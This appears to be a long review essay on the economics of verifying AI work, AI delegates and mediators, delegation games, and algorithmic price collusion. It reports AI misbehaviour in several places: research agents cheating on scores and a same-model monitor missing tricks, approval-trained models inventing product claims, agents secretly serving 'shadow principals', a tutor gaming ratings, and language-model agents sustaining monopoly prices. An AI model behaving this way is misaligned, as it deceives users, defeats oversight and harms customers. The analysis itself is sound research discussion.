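Catalini, Hui and Wu (2026), in *Some Simple Economics of AGI*, are economists who expect checking to fall behind. In the simplest version of their model, every task has two costs:

cost to automate = difficulty ÷ computing power

cost to verify = expert's wage × time until the result shows ÷ expert's experience

The cost to automate falls as computing power grows, but the cost to verify depends on people and how long they must wait for results. A programmer learns almost immediately that a program won't compile, while an investor may wait years to learn whether an investment was sound. The formula includes the whole wait, even if reading the paperwork takes an hour, because someone has to be accountable for the result in the meantime.

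Suppose an expert with an experience level of 2 earns $100 an hour, and a firm will spend up to $1,000 on checking a task. The firm can then afford to check any task whose result shows within 20 hours. That is far too short to check what a pupil remembers five years after the tutoring ends.

An economy with ten equally important tasks might look like this:

| | People can afford to check | Too expensive to check |
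|---|---|---|
| **Cheap to automate** | 4 tasks | 3 tasks |
| **Expensive to automate** | 1 task | 2 tasks |

The *measurability gap* is the difference between the share of tasks AI agents can do cheaply and the share people can afford to check. Here those shares are 70% and 50%, so the gap is 20 percentage points. This figure understates the danger, because firms could automate three tasks, or 30%, that people can't afford to check. Catalini and colleagues call these three tasks the "Runaway Risk Zone". If computing power grew until agents could do all ten tasks cheaply, the gap would be 50 points and half the economy would be in that zone.

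They also expect experts to become scarcer. People learn to judge work by doing its routine parts when they are young, and firms are giving those parts to agents. In the model, if routine work falls from 40% of people's time to 10% while deliberate practice stays at 10%, experience eventually drops by 60% and each check costs two and a half times as much. Whenever the remaining experts correct an agent's mistakes, they also produce training data for their replacements.

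### Why a firm would skip the check

Suppose an agent's work has a 10% chance of containing a hidden flaw that does $1,000 of damage, and a $30 check would catch it. The check is worthwhile because it prevents $100 of damage on average. But if outsiders bear 80% of the damage, the firm's expected loss is only $20, so it saves $10 on average by skipping the check. Customers who can't see the difference will buy from whoever is cheaper, so a firm that keeps checking loses sales to those that don't.

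This is another race to the bottom, which Catalini and colleagues derive formally. Firms check too little whenever they bear less than the full harm, partly because rivals can use the tools and lessons that each firm's checking produces. The main remedy Catalini and colleagues propose is liability. A firm that had to pay for all the damage would buy the $30 check, and an insurer might insist on it.

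Liability works only if someone can eventually establish the harm. One of their own examples is an AI tutor that keeps its ratings high by giving pupils the answers instead of making them struggle. A former pupil who can't do algebra at thirty is unlikely to trace this to the tutor, let alone prove it in court.

### What follows from the model

Catalini and colleagues prove several results, but each depends on equations they chose. For example, they prove that agents can cheaply do every task once there is enough computing power. This follows from their choice to divide difficulty by computing power, and it would fail if some tasks needed something that computing power can't supply. They also prove that experience declines when routine work does, unless people practice more, and that bigger checking budgets, more practice and faster feedback all help people keep up.

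Catalini and colleagues do not prove that the gap between what AI agents can do and what people can check must keep growing. Once agents can do everything, the gap depends only on how much people can check, so any improvement in checking narrows it. Their core model also holds wages and checking budgets fixed, and they only sketch what happens when these change.

The most important assumption is that checking stays tied to human time, which is partly a matter of definition. Once a check is automated, as with a standard software test, Catalini and colleagues reclassify it as execution, so human checking includes only what nobody has automated yet. They accept that some work is far easier to check than to do, including mathematical proofs and protein-folding predictions. How much of the economy consists of such work is an empirical question that can't be settled by definition.

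Their formula also combines an expert's hours with the wait for a result. AI could save many of the hours, but it can't shorten the wait to see how a pupil is doing at thirty. The best substitute for waiting is an early sign that predicts the later result. In the model, experienced people supply this by foreseeing how things will turn out. An AI system trained on the records of pupils who left school fifteen years ago might learn to do the same, if the schools had kept the right records and teaching had not changed too much since. Human time may therefore be less of a limit than Catalini and colleagues assume, but calendar time is still a serious one.

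### When one AI checks another

Firms will be tempted to let AI do the checking. In the model, the cost of AI checking falls as computing power grows, so the gap eventually closes. But the formula for AI checking leaves out the wait for results, so judging what a pupil knows at thirty costs no more than finding a spelling mistake today.

Catalini and colleagues distrust the apparent improvement because an agent and its checker may share blind spots. Suppose an agent makes a serious error in 10% of its jobs. If the checker's blind spots are unrelated to the agent's and it misses one error in ten, errors would remain in 1% of jobs. A checker trained on the same data and prone to the same mistakes might miss eight in ten, leaving errors in 8% of jobs. In both cases, the firm could truthfully report that it had checked every job. Adding more checkers with the same blind spots would hardly help.

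In the model, this problem multiplies the rate at which agents drift away from what people want. Catalini and colleagues assume the multiplier is much larger than one but do not estimate it. The multiplier probably varies a great deal. A checker that can run a physical test, or see information the agent never had, should share fewer of the agent's mistakes than a second copy of the agent would.

### Ten problems with a score

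AI agents can already do impressive work when someone else supplies the measure. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) had agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 try to reduce ten kinds of bad behavior in small language models, including deception, unsupported claims, and sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief). For each problem, five agents worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. They read earlier research, proposed a training method, tried it for about half an hour on one chip, checked the score, and tried again.

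The best methods reduced all ten problems. They also worked on a test the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times larger. In a separate trial, Claude Sonnet 5 trained an early version of the slightly stronger Opus 4.8. The resulting model scored 65% on an audit covering all ten problems, compared with 72% for the version Anthropic released.

Chen and colleagues also paid 28 experienced safety researchers to spend up to eight hours each developing ideas for seven of the problems. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after about six hours on average. Chen and colleagues don't regard this as a direct comparison, because the safety researchers could not test and revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts. A fairer conclusion is that agents can search through methods faster and more cheaply than people can, at about $4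 an hour compared with $150.

People had chosen the ten problems and built most of the tests, and an economy that optimizes proxies lacks that part of the work. Chen and colleagues note that the agents have nothing to improve when a problem has no test, and that their methods may have damaged abilities nobody measured.

### Ninety-two choices without one

*TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested a kind of judgment for which there is no agreed score. Ten AI safety researchers rated research proposals written by Claude Opus 4.6, discussed their disagreements in pairs, and revised their ratings. Baig and colleagues kept 92 pairs of proposals in which a researcher felt strongly confident and had rated one proposal at least two points higher on a five-point scale. They estimate that other experienced researchers would pick the same proposal 77% of the time. The best AI model, Claude Fable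 5, did so 60% of the time, and no other model did clearly better than chance. When limited to brief reasoning, Fable 5 matched the experts' choice only 48% of the time.

Claude Opus 4.8 was among the models that failed to beat chance in *TASTE*, although it powered the successful agents in the experiment by Chen and colleagues. This result fits the view that AI advances fastest where there is a score to improve, but the experiments differ in too many ways to show how much of the contrast comes from measurability. For example, the agents could repeatedly try methods and see the results, while the models in *TASTE* read two proposals and chose between them.

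*TASTE* also measures agreement with researchers, not whether they were right. Nobody carried out the proposals, so a model that disagreed with the experts may sometimes have picked the better one. Before the discussions and the filtering, the experts agreed with each other only 53% of the time. A reader of *TASTE* calculated that the experts had spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought that neither they nor the models had enough time or information to form a considered opinion.

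Results elsewhere are mixed. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts scored 72 AI-generated research ideas in 12 fields. GPT-6 Astra's scores correlated with theirs at 0.59, about as well as the experts' correlated with each other (0.57), though it did worse at judging whether an idea was sound. Six systems had produced the ideas, which may have made good and bad ones easier to tell apart. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compares the research that AI models propose with the research people went on to pursue. Newer models' proposals were no closer to what people pursued than older models' were. Reviewers thought the proposals without a human counterpart were the least likely to succeed.

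*TASTE* offers a small piece of evidence on shared blind spots. Each proposal answered a question, and Baig and colleagues told both people and models not to focus on how well it did so, but the models did anyway. When Baig and colleagues hid the question, the models' accuracy rose by 17 percentage points on pairs of proposals that answered the same question. There were only 18 such pairs, but a panel of these models would probably have repeated the mistake instead of correcting it.

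### Once people are paid by the new measure

Edelman and colleagues suggest an AI intermediary that would represent thousands of customers and use better measurement to pay companies according to how much those customers benefited, judged by the customers' own values. A gym would earn money when its members stayed energetic and healthy, instead of when they forgot to cancel their memberships. In the tutoring example, the intermediary could pay firms for how well students understood the material, which would give the firms a reason to teach for understanding.

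They would also have a reason to aim for high scores on whatever measure of understanding the intermediary used. Issues in Science and Technology's *Escaping AI’s Measurement Trap* argues that every measure becomes less reliable under this kind of pressure. It gives the example of Volkswagen, whose engineers wrote software that detected emissions tests and changed how the car ran during them. AI models can learn to game measures like this without anyone telling them to. The article recommends using several measures that limit each other, having independent reviewers check whether they still track what matters, and retiring any that fail.

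The experiment by Chen and colleagues gives some support to using several measures. The agents' score multiplied their progress on three to five tests and took the root, much like √(*m* · *u*) in the tutoring example, so neglecting any one test brought the whole score to zero. When agents trained against a single test, the improvement did not carry over to others. Chen and colleagues also caught cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts. In most of these, the agent resubmitted the same method to try for a higher score by chance. The cheating monitor ran on the same model as the agents, so it may have missed tricks that the model would not recognize as cheating. The hidden test was useful partly because it didn't depend on the monitor's judgment.

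An intermediary could copy this by giving a random sample of pupils a test that the tutoring firms had never seen, and holding back part of the payment until it had retested some of those pupils five years later. This might work well for algebra, but it is harder to see what the hidden test would be for a service that promises to make people less lonely. The intermediary would have to rely largely on interviews, and an AI companion could learn to get good answers, as a social media platform could with surveys. Edelman and colleagues list how to measure social connection in a way that resists manipulation as one of the open questions.

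## Whether the tools need aligned AI first

The AI intermediary that would pay tutoring firms for their pupils' understanding is also a product that a company trains and sells, so customers need a way to tell whether it works. If they judge it by ratings, benchmark scores and sales, they are still relying on the kind of proxies it was supposed to replace.

The same worry applies to most of the tools in the proposal. As an argument, it has four steps:

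1. The tools work through AI delegates, mediators and monitors.
2. They help only if the delegates track what their principals want, and the mediators and monitors track what is true.
3. Developers and customers judge these systems by approval, benchmarks and market share, which are proxies.
4. The tools therefore have the fault that they are meant to cure.

If the argument is sound, somebody has to solve intent alignment before AI can do much for coordination. That would be a particular problem for people who hope to use AI-assisted agreements to slow a dangerous race between AI developers, since they need the agreements before alignment is solved.

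A few tools avoid the problem because they don't depend on an AI system's judgment. A smart contract, for example, can hold the trucking firms' deposits without any assessment of what either firm wants. But the larger part of the proposal is delegates, mediators and auditors, which do depend on that judgment.

### How much alignment a tool needs

Suppose an AI mediator proposes that both trucking firms limit their drivers to 50 hours a week. Each firm can ask its accountant whether it would earn less under the proposal than it does now, and refuse if so, without knowing why the mediator chose that figure. Suppose also that the best possible deal would bring each firm an extra $10,000 a month, but the mediator is biased or careless and finds one that brings A $7,000 and B $4,000. Both firms are still better off than with no deal. As long as people can evaluate an offer and refuse it, a poor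 mediator mostly wastes some of the possible gains.

Much of the work of coordination is hard to do but easy to check. Each of a thousand fish farmers can tell whether a proposed meeting time suits them, and a lawyer can confirm a loophole once an AI system has pointed it out. An AI auditor that reports a violation can show the record that proves it, although a report of no violations is harder to check.

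Forethought takes a similar view. It thinks no one has yet solved the problem of making a delegate serve its principal's real interests instead of telling them what they like to hear. But it thinks current systems are already aligned well enough in practice for many purposes.

The argument for needing aligned AI first is much stronger when people can't check the tool's results. A mother who asks an AI delegate to find a school that will leave her daughter fond of reading won't know for years whether it chose well. A tool for fixing an incentive fault can often work with modest alignment, because people already know what they want and can see whether they got it. When a tool is meant to fix a measurement fault, people have to trust it about something they can't see for themselves.

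### Whether users would abandon a disloyal agent

Market share may be a better proxy than the argument assumes. Krier expects companies to compete to offer loyal agents, because people will keep an agent only if it gets them something they value. People stay on social networks partly because their friends are there, but this effect is much weaker for AI agents. As the barriers to switching approach zero, he writes, "parasitic agents get quickly identified and abandoned". He also thinks many different agents are safer than one central AI system. If the central system were misaligned, the result could be a catastrophe, whereas millions of people using different agents are running a huge experiment from which everyone can learn.

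This depends on users noticing disloyalty. Suppose an agent makes 200 purchases a year for its user. On one in ten, it picks a seller that pays the agent's developer a commission, and the user pays $4 more. The user loses $80 a year, spread over twenty purchases that all look normal. In Anthropic's Project Deal, people with the weaker model got worse prices but rated their deals just as fair. Krier himself says the hardest practical part is designing an agent that is aligned with its user and producing evidence that it is.

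Stocker and Lehr (2025), in *Principal-Agent Dynamics and Digital (Platform) Economics in the Age of Agentic AI*, use the term *shadow principals* for the developers, platforms, advertisers and others whose aims an agent may serve while it appears to work only for its user. They can influence an agent through its training data or the information it retrieves, and the user may never find out. Advertisers have a growing reason to do this, because they pay websites for human attention and there is less of it to buy when agents do the browsing. Stocker and Lehr think companies may therefore move some of their advertising budgets to AI development.

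Stocker and Lehr also describe how leaving an agent could become difficult. An agent that has spent years learning a user's habits is more useful than any replacement, so its memory could lock the user in. The agent may also change what the user wants, which makes the user's satisfaction a poor test of its loyalty. They add that the better an agent serves someone, the more that person trusts it and the more harm it can do if it goes wrong. Krier wants users to control the profile an agent builds of them. A right to take that profile to a competitor would make it easier to leave.

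Stocker and Lehr analyze incentives and do not measure how often agents serve shadow principals. Outsiders should also be able to catch some kinds of disloyalty that users miss. A consumer magazine could give ten agents the same list of 5,000 purchases and publish what each one spent, which would probably expose the $4 markup. Customers in Krier's market could then avoid the disloyal agents. The magazine would have much more trouble comparing ten agents that give career advice.

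### Training a model on what an audience prefers

El and Zou trained language models on the messages that simulated audiences preferred, and their experiment shows what can happen when approval is the only measure. Each audience had twenty members with different personalities, who wrote down their thoughts before choosing a message. The first version of the training used only the winning messages, while the second also taught the models to predict the audience members' thoughts. Each task used 1,024 real items for training, such as descriptions of electronics on Amazon, and another 1,024 for testing.

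The table shows results from the second version. The gain is the trained model's success rate against its untrained version, minus 50 percentage points. False claims are misrepresentations of a product in the sales task and disinformation in the other two.

| Task and model | Gain (percentage points) | False claims before | False claims after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 0.5 | 0.91% | 1.27% |
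| Sales, Llama | 5.9 | 2.28% | 2.60% |
| Elections, Qwen | 3.0 | 5.70% | 7.23% |
| Elections, Llama | 4.9 | 5.08% | 6.41% |
| Social media, Qwen | 7.5 | 1.66% | 4.79% |
| Social media, Llama | 2.4 | 7.78% | 5.53% |

In one example, the untrained model wrote a sales pitch for a sports watch case that didn't mention the material. After the first kind of training, the pitch included the phrase "high-quality materials". After the second, it described the case as soft, flexible silicone, which appeared nowhere in the product description.

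Greater popularity and lower accuracy did not always go together. Qwen's sales pitches became less accurate but hardly won more often, while Llama's social media posts became both more popular and more accurate. One explanation is that the readers, who couldn't check the facts, rewarded something else, such as vivid detail. Accuracy could then rise or fall, though it usually fell.

El and Zou note that real people know things the simulated ones did not and might punish false claims. They also expect sellers to start training their models to persuade AI shoppers instead of people. This could make the problem worse, but an AI shopper could also look up the manufacturer's specifications before buying the watch case. Some developers have added safeguards. OpenAI's service for customizing models rejected El and Zou's election data, but they found no comparable restriction on sales or social media.

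These were small, older models persuading strangers, not representing a principal. A delegate's developer might face similar pressure if users see only the delegate's report of what it did. Users would probably rather hear "this was the best price available" than "I may have missed a better one", and they never see the other offers.

### Starting with the thermostat

People can come to trust the tools gradually. Krier expects them to begin by letting agents settle office temperatures, household chores and parking disputes. If this goes well, they could move on to conflicts over planning and perhaps one day to disputes between states. Forethought also sees low-stakes uses as a training ground. One advocate of this approach thinks existing models could already help society decide well enough to see the value of better tools and build them, but accepts that the plan fails if AI progress becomes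 extremely fast.

An agent's success in small disputes is evidence that it is reliable, but that reliability may not carry over to high-stakes ones. If an agent settles 3,000 thermostat disputes without a serious error, its error rate in such disputes is probably below one in a thousand. But hardly anyone gains by corrupting a thermostat negotiation. A foreign intelligence service would have a strong reason to attack an arms negotiation, and Forethought says the security needed for high-stakes uses isn't possible today. An AI system with aims of its own might also behave well until it had more to gain by behaving badly. And if most of the tools ran on the same model, they would all handle the same kinds of conflict badly, as a reader of Forethought's proposal pointed out.

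Decisions for a city have higher stakes than decisions for an office, and their results also take longer to judge. People know by the afternoon whether they are too cold, but they may need twenty years to judge a planning decision. An agent's record on thermostats is little evidence of whether it can make good planning decisions. It would be safer to raise the stakes while keeping the results easy to check, for example by moving from thermostats to apartment leases and then to a pact on drivers' hours.

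Forethought suggests a useful test for AI arbitrators. The AI would receive all the evidence in real disputes and reach its own conclusions, while human arbitrators still made the binding decisions. Developers could study the AI's rulings in serious cases without exposing anyone to its mistakes. Agreement with human arbitrators is only a proxy for fairness, but it's a reasonable one because the parties already accept human rulings.

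Bootstrapping therefore answers the circularity argument where people can check the tool independently. It helps much less when schools want to know how much exam drilling is right, because they have no trusted rulings to compare with the AI system's.

### If every AI system were aligned with its principal

The dependence might also run the other way, since races to the bottom might continue even if somebody solved intent alignment. Christiano and Critch debated this in the comments on Critch's *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*.

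Christiano thought the production web was really a story about misaligned AI. If a company's AI chief executive served the shareholders, the company would automate and grow like its competitors, but the shareholders would get the proceeds. He asked why such an executive would let food and oxygen run out when it could put as much effort into securing them as into building factories.

Critch replied that alignment is a matter of degree and that competition can reduce it. In his version, the board at first meets the AI executive regularly to correct its course. These meetings slow the company, so the board tells the executive to carry on without them, even if the executive warns that its decisions will suit the board less well. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but the boards fail to agree to stop.

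Christiano sees an AI executive that keeps its board happy from day to day, but drifts away from what the board really wants, as a central example of misalignment. Another participant suggested that they might be imagining meetings that take different amounts of effort. If a small team can correct the AI executive in a couple of days, it was only slightly misaligned to begin with, and the boards' failure to coordinate causes most of the damage. If correcting it takes a large share of the effort that went into training it, it was poorly aligned from the start.

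They also disagreed about how much a company gains by neglecting human needs. Christiano thought the advantage was tiny. He imagined an economy in which people save 99% of their income on average and one person saves only 95%. By the time the economy had grown 10,000-fold, he estimated, that person's share of it would have fallen by about half. (If wealth grows in proportion to the savings rate, the share would fall by only about a third.)

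Critch agreed that supporting humans would take few resources in the long run, but he worried about the early stages of the race. He expected AI systems to bargain successfully over simple objectives, such as more production, but not over complicated ones, such as safeguarding human values. The tutoring firms had a similar problem when they could make a pact only about exam practice. Christiano asked for a concrete example of how industries in rival countries would cooperate better than the countries themselves, since a firm that gave away its knowledge would lose out. Critch suggested that two monopolies might agree to charge each other less, but he and Christiano did not settle the point.

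Another participant thought that good alignment would prevent most of these disasters. Aligned AI advisers would warn the leaders of the major powers that the race was about to kill them. Those leaders are few enough to negotiate a slowdown and powerful enough to enforce it. A further reply was that leaders might hand military decisions to AI systems that meant well but were worse at handling conflict than anyone realized.

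Christiano and Critch partly agreed. Christiano accepted that an aligned AI system doesn't automatically bargain well, and that making cooperation easier would help with many dangers. But he thought alignment research was the easier way to make progress, and that coordination among reasonably aligned AI systems would be much like coordination among people. Critch did not want existing alignment researchers to change fields. He argued that companies already have strong reasons to make AI do what they want, so newcomers could contribute more by working on bargaining and governance.

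Christiano's objection seems right about the final outcome, since people who own well-aligned companies should not starve. But a good alignment method won't help if a company's board believes competition prevents it from using the method. If coordination among AI systems resembles coordination among people, it will fail in some of the same ways.

### Aligned negotiators that still fail

The Cuban Missile Crisis is one such near-failure. Torges, in *Coordination challenges for preventing AI conflict*, points out that the American and Soviet governments both regarded nuclear war as a catastrophe and still came close to starting one. In this most important sense, both were aligned with human values. He argues that greater intelligence on both sides would not have guaranteed peace either, for two reasons.

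Negotiators may fail to reach a deal because they have different ideas of what is fair. Suppose two farming districts share a river. One has most of the farmland and thinks water should be divided in proportion to farmland, so its AI delegate accepts nothing below 65%. The other thinks each district should get half, but its delegate will accept as little as 45%. Each delegate faithfully represents its district and refuses offers it considers unfair so that nobody can exploit it. Their minimums add up to 110% of the water, so they cannot reach a deal.

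The other reason is that negotiators may start with different beliefs about each other. If one delegate makes a threat it intends to carry out and the other thinks it is a bluff, the conflict can escalate. AI systems might acquire such beliefs from the opponents they faced in training, or even from random differences in how training began.

Torges compares this to people from different cultures playing the ultimatum game, in which one player proposes how to split some money and both get nothing if the other refuses. In research he cites, average offers from Western university students usually fell between 42% and 48%, while average offers across fifteen small-scale societies ranged from 25% to 57%. Some studies also find less cooperation between people from different cultures, but Torges considers this weak evidence because the players may simply have distrusted strangers.

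A commenter on Critch's post had suggested leaving the problem to the AI systems, since each one, if aligned, could help design more cooperative successors. Torges doubts this is safe. Any shared standard of fairness will favor one side, so the systems would have to bargain over which standard to use, and that bargaining could fail for the same reasons. He accepts that many advanced systems may be reasonable enough to agree on a standard, but nothing guarantees that training will produce such systems.

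He thinks today's developers are in a better position because they know less. If neither developer can tell which standard will favor its own system, both can focus on avoiding disaster. They could train their systems to be compatible, or build one system together. The systems might also be compatible by accident if developers use similar methods or the same bargaining software. That would be a benefit of many tools sharing one model, although they would also share its weaknesses.

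### Alignment and cooperation as separate requirements

Sourbut, Hammond and Wood (2024), in *Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games*, give the distinction a mathematical form. In a delegation game, each principal leaves the decision to an AI agent, and the agents play against each other. For example, suppose two firms' agents each get 99 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, while an agent that defects alone gets 100 and leaves the other with 0. Both agents pursue their firms' goals exactly and make no mistakes, yet both defect, and each firm gets 1 instead of 99. Sourbut and colleagues prove that the loss in games like this can be arbitrarily close to the full difference between the best and worst payoffs.

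They measure four things:

- how closely each agent's preferences match its principal's
- how well each agent pursues its own preferences
- how similar the agents' preferences are to each other
- how well the agents work together despite their differences

"Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games" proves that four measures are independent: how closely each agent's preferences match its principal's, how capable each agent is, how similar the agents' preferences are to one another, and how well the agents work together. If any three are held fixed, then for every possible value of the fourth there is a game in which it takes that value. Better alignment between each agent and its principal therefore can't guarantee cooperation, and agents that cooperate perfectly may still be pursuing the wrong goals.

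Even agents that are perfectly aligned with their principals and fully capable, individually and together, may not maximize their principals' total benefit. This can happen when the principals want different things, because an aligned agent can have the right preferences but give them the wrong weight. Suppose two neighbors' agents decide who can use a shared electric car charger tonight. One neighbor would lose $200 of work without it, and the other would lose $20. If the first neighbor's agent scores its principal's need as 10 and the second's agent scores its principal's need as 50, agents that maximize their combined score will give the charger to the neighbor who needs it less.

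Sourbut and colleagues also simulated randomly generated games, many with only about ten possible outcomes. The principals did better as each of the four measures improved. Alignment mattered more than capability in the small games, which the researchers attribute to coordination being easy with so few outcomes. Larger races, such as one among a thousand fish farms instead of two, may depend more on the ability to cooperate.

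In another test, they tried to estimate the four measures from a limited record of how the agents had played. They found alignment far easier to estimate than capability. But they assumed that the record included what each outcome was worth to the principals. A trucking firm could get that information from its accounts, but a school could not.

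## Collusion, exploitation and unequal bargaining power

AI delegates can serve their principals perfectly, cooperate perfectly with each other, and still harm everyone else. Suppose the two trucking firms make a pact about prices instead of drivers' hours. Carrying a load costs either firm $60. When they compete, both charge $70 and customers send 100 loads a month, half with each firm. If both charged $90, customers would send only 70 loads.

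| | Both charge $70 | Both charge $90 |
|---|---|---|
| Loads a month | 100 | 70 |
| Profit of each firm | $500 | $1,050 |
| Customers' loss compared with $70 | – | $1,700 |

Customers pay $20 more for each of the 70 loads they still send, or $1,400 in total. If demand falls steadily as the price rises, they also lose about $300 of value on the 30 loads they no longer send. The firms together gain only $1,100.

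The firms face the same problem with prices as with drivers' hours. Each could gain by charging slightly less than $90 and taking the other's customers, so without a pact they end up back at $70. AI could help them make and keep a pact on prices, just as it could for hours. A mediator could find the most profitable price, a smart contract could hold deposits against undercutting, and a confidential auditor could read every invoice and report only that neither firm had sold below $90. A pact on safe hours would probably raise prices as well, because the firms would need more drivers, but it would make the roads safer.

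### High prices without a pact

Sellers may not need an agreement to keep prices high. In 2020, Calvano and colleagues found that simple trial-and-error programs could learn to keep prices above the competitive level in a simulated market. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (2026) reviews similar evidence from real markets. For example, profit margins on German petrol rose where two local competitors both adopted pricing software, but not where only one did.

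Language models can collude too. *Sticky Collusion* (2026) describes a small pilot in which copies of GPT-6-Luna, an OpenAI model, ran both firms in each of five simulated markets. The competitive price was $1.47, and a monopolist would have charged $1.93. In three markets, both firms settled in a band around the monopoly price, and in the other two they charged more. When the experimenters replaced one of the colluding firms with a fresh agent, the newcomer usually broke the pattern by starting with a higher price, which did not help customers.

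High prices don't prove that the agents are running a cartel. A cartel lasts only if its members punish anyone who undercuts the others, and Tran and Yu (2026) tested for this punishment in *Is Anyone Enforcing the Cartel?* They copied a running market, forced one agent in the copy to cut its price for one round, and compared its rival's next move with the rival's move in the original. One of the nine pricing agents that had only a prompt and no special training punished the cut, and most of the agents that wrote about price wars never started one.

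Tran and Yu also trained a small model against two kinds of rival. It learned to keep prices high but never to punish price cuts when the rival copied its last price, and it learned to match price cuts when the rival cheated. Both versions could earn about as much as a cartel when paired with copies of themselves, but only the second would have responded to a price cut, and only in four of nine training runs. A competition authority couldn't tell the two versions apart from prices and profits alone. Tran and Yu argue that the difference matters because an enforced cartel calls for a different remedy than high prices that come from agents misreading their market. The authority might be able to use their test if companies had to hand over working copies of their pricing agents.

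How a company sets up its agent also affects whether prices stay high. Bichler, Hierhager and colleagues (2026), in *How language model agents reshape price competition*, studied sellers of identical goods, where competition normally pushes prices down close to cost. Agents that saw the full history of both sellers' prices and named a new price every round could keep prices high. Prices moved towards the competitive level when both sellers used agents that saw only summaries of their own profits and periodically set the odds of charging each possible price. The same clear view of rivals' behavior that helps people keep a good agreement can also help sellers avoid competing.

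Some evidence points the other way. *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* (2026) predicts that high prices are harder to sustain when some agents are less patient than others, because the impatient ones have more to gain by undercutting now. Most experiments also have only two sellers, and both theory and laboratory studies of people suggest that collusion gets harder as the number of firms grows. The difficulty that keeps a thousand fish farmers from making a pact also protects customers in a market with a thousand sellers, and customers could lose that protection if AI made large pacts easy.

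### When rivals want to slow down together

Competition law mostly targets agreements between people, so it may not cover pricing agents that keep prices high without such an agreement. Companies that openly discuss holding back their products, even for safety, face more legal risk.

On September 18, 2026, four paying users filed a proposed class action in a California federal court against Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI face lawsuit claiming AI slowdown harms subscribers*. They claim the companies broke antitrust law by agreeing to coordinate a slowdown in AI development. Stan (2026), in *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit*, reports that the complaint relies on the companies' public statements. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had written that coordinating the pace of development would need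 an antitrust waiver, and OpenAI's Sam Altman had said his company would not wait for one. A news search in December found no ruling.

Like the trucking firms' customers, the users may get a worse product for their money, while many of the people a slowdown might protect have never paid for a subscription.

In *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks*, Felstead (2025) warns that fear of antitrust action, even if unfounded, could deter AI developers from working together on safety. His examples of joint work include testing each other's models, reporting accidents, and pausing development if a model crosses a danger threshold. A pause may look like an agreement to restrict output, a classic antitrust offense, and sharing technical details could reveal commercially sensitive information. He suggests new legislation or official guidance to clarify what the law permits.

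AI companies have asked Congress and regulators for a broad exemption that would allow a coordinated slowdown. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, the Trump administration dismissed the request as "moat-digging", meaning an attempt to keep out competitors. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call it a ruse.

Antitrust experts seem to prefer something narrower than an exemption. *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a poll of experts with varied politics by the U.S. Chamber of Commerce, a business lobby, found that most opposed an exemption but would welcome guidance from the agencies. One suggested that the Justice Department reply promptly when companies ask in advance whether a plan is acceptable, and noted that industries have often used safety as cover for standards that reduced competition. Another thought that a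 Supreme Court precedent might prevent the agencies from weighing safety benefits against harm to competition, and a third wanted the government to regulate AI directly.

Confidential auditors could let developers check each other's safety tests without seeing each other's product plans, but this wouldn't settle whether developers are allowed to agree to slow down. If a government required the same slowdown by law, they wouldn't need to agree on it among themselves.

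### Tools that help outsiders more than conspirators

Forethought accepts that the tools it proposes could help people fix prices, run crime rings or plot coups. It also worries that people may become more selfish if automated enforcement replaces the social ties that now reward decent behavior. It proposes building "defense-favoured" coordination technology by choosing tools and designs that do more to protect people than to help those who would harm them.

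It gives three reasons for going ahead. The benefits could be very large, and include helping the rest of society organize against a cartel or a coup. Others will probably build the tools anyway, with less care. And some tools seem hard to misuse, such as group discussions that everyone can inspect, or software that everyone can use to find weaknesses in a constitution.

Another argument in Forethought's favor is that small groups with a clear shared interest already find it fairly easy to organize, so easier coordination might help large, scattered groups more. The two trucking firms could fix prices over lunch, but their customers have no easy way to respond together. With AI agents, the customers could offer one firm all their loads for a year at $80 each. On the same demand figures, they would send 85 loads a month, and the firm would earn $1,700 a month instead of $1,050. The other firm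 couldn't punish it by cutting prices, because the customers would already have signed.

Another tool is meant for outsiders from the start. An oversight body would give an AI system access to an institution's internal records, and the system would flag where they contradicted the institution's public claims. Forethought mentions the British Post Office, where a faulty IT system led to hundreds of wrongful prosecutions that better oversight might have prevented.

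But it is much less clear how to build the confidential tools safely. A service that matches people with similar goals needs to know what they privately want. If many others can see this information, companies and governments can use it for surveillance, and if nobody can, criminals can use the service to find partners. Forethought does not know how to resolve this and has seen no convincing analysis of which tools are best. The choice of tools also depends on who ought to have more power, which a software designer can't settle.

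### An AI that cannot cheat

Ao and Wu (2026), in *Moral AI and the Erosion of Its Own Demand*, show how AI agents that refuse to cheat could make cooperation possible and then disappear. Giving people such agents may therefore be less safe than it seems.

In their model, strangers meet in pairs to play a prisoner's dilemma. In the numerical example, each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, that player gets 5 and the other gets 0. Some people are selfish and care only about these payoffs. Others are *conditional cooperators*, who value mutual cooperation for its own sake and get an extra 3 from it, for a total of 6. Nobody can see which type a stranger is.

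Suppose 40% of people are conditional cooperators. If one of them thinks the other player will cooperate with probability *q*, cooperating is worth 6*q* and defecting is worth 5*q* + (1 − *q*). Cooperating is better only if *q* is above 50%. Since selfish people always defect, *q* can't be higher than 40%, so everyone defects and gets 1.

Now everyone can choose between a "moral AI", which can only cooperate, and an unconstrained one, and can see which the other player has chosen:

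1. A conditional cooperator who meets a moral AI knows that it will cooperate, and cooperates too, since 6 is better than 5.
2. The first person to adopt a moral AI therefore gets 6 from the 40% who are conditional cooperators and 0 from everyone else. This averages 2.4, which is better than 1.
3. Others follow until 70% of the conditional cooperators, or 28% of the population, use a moral AI. The remaining conditional cooperators have unconstrained AIs and cooperate only with the moral ones.
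4. Selfish people keep unconstrained AIs and defect. They get 5 when they meet a moral AI and 1 otherwise, an average of 2.12.

Conditional cooperators average only 1.31, not counting the extra value they place on cooperating. Both groups are better off than before, but the selfish group gains more. Ao and Wu assume that whichever type earns more becomes more common over time. The table shows the results of their equations as conditional cooperators become rarer.

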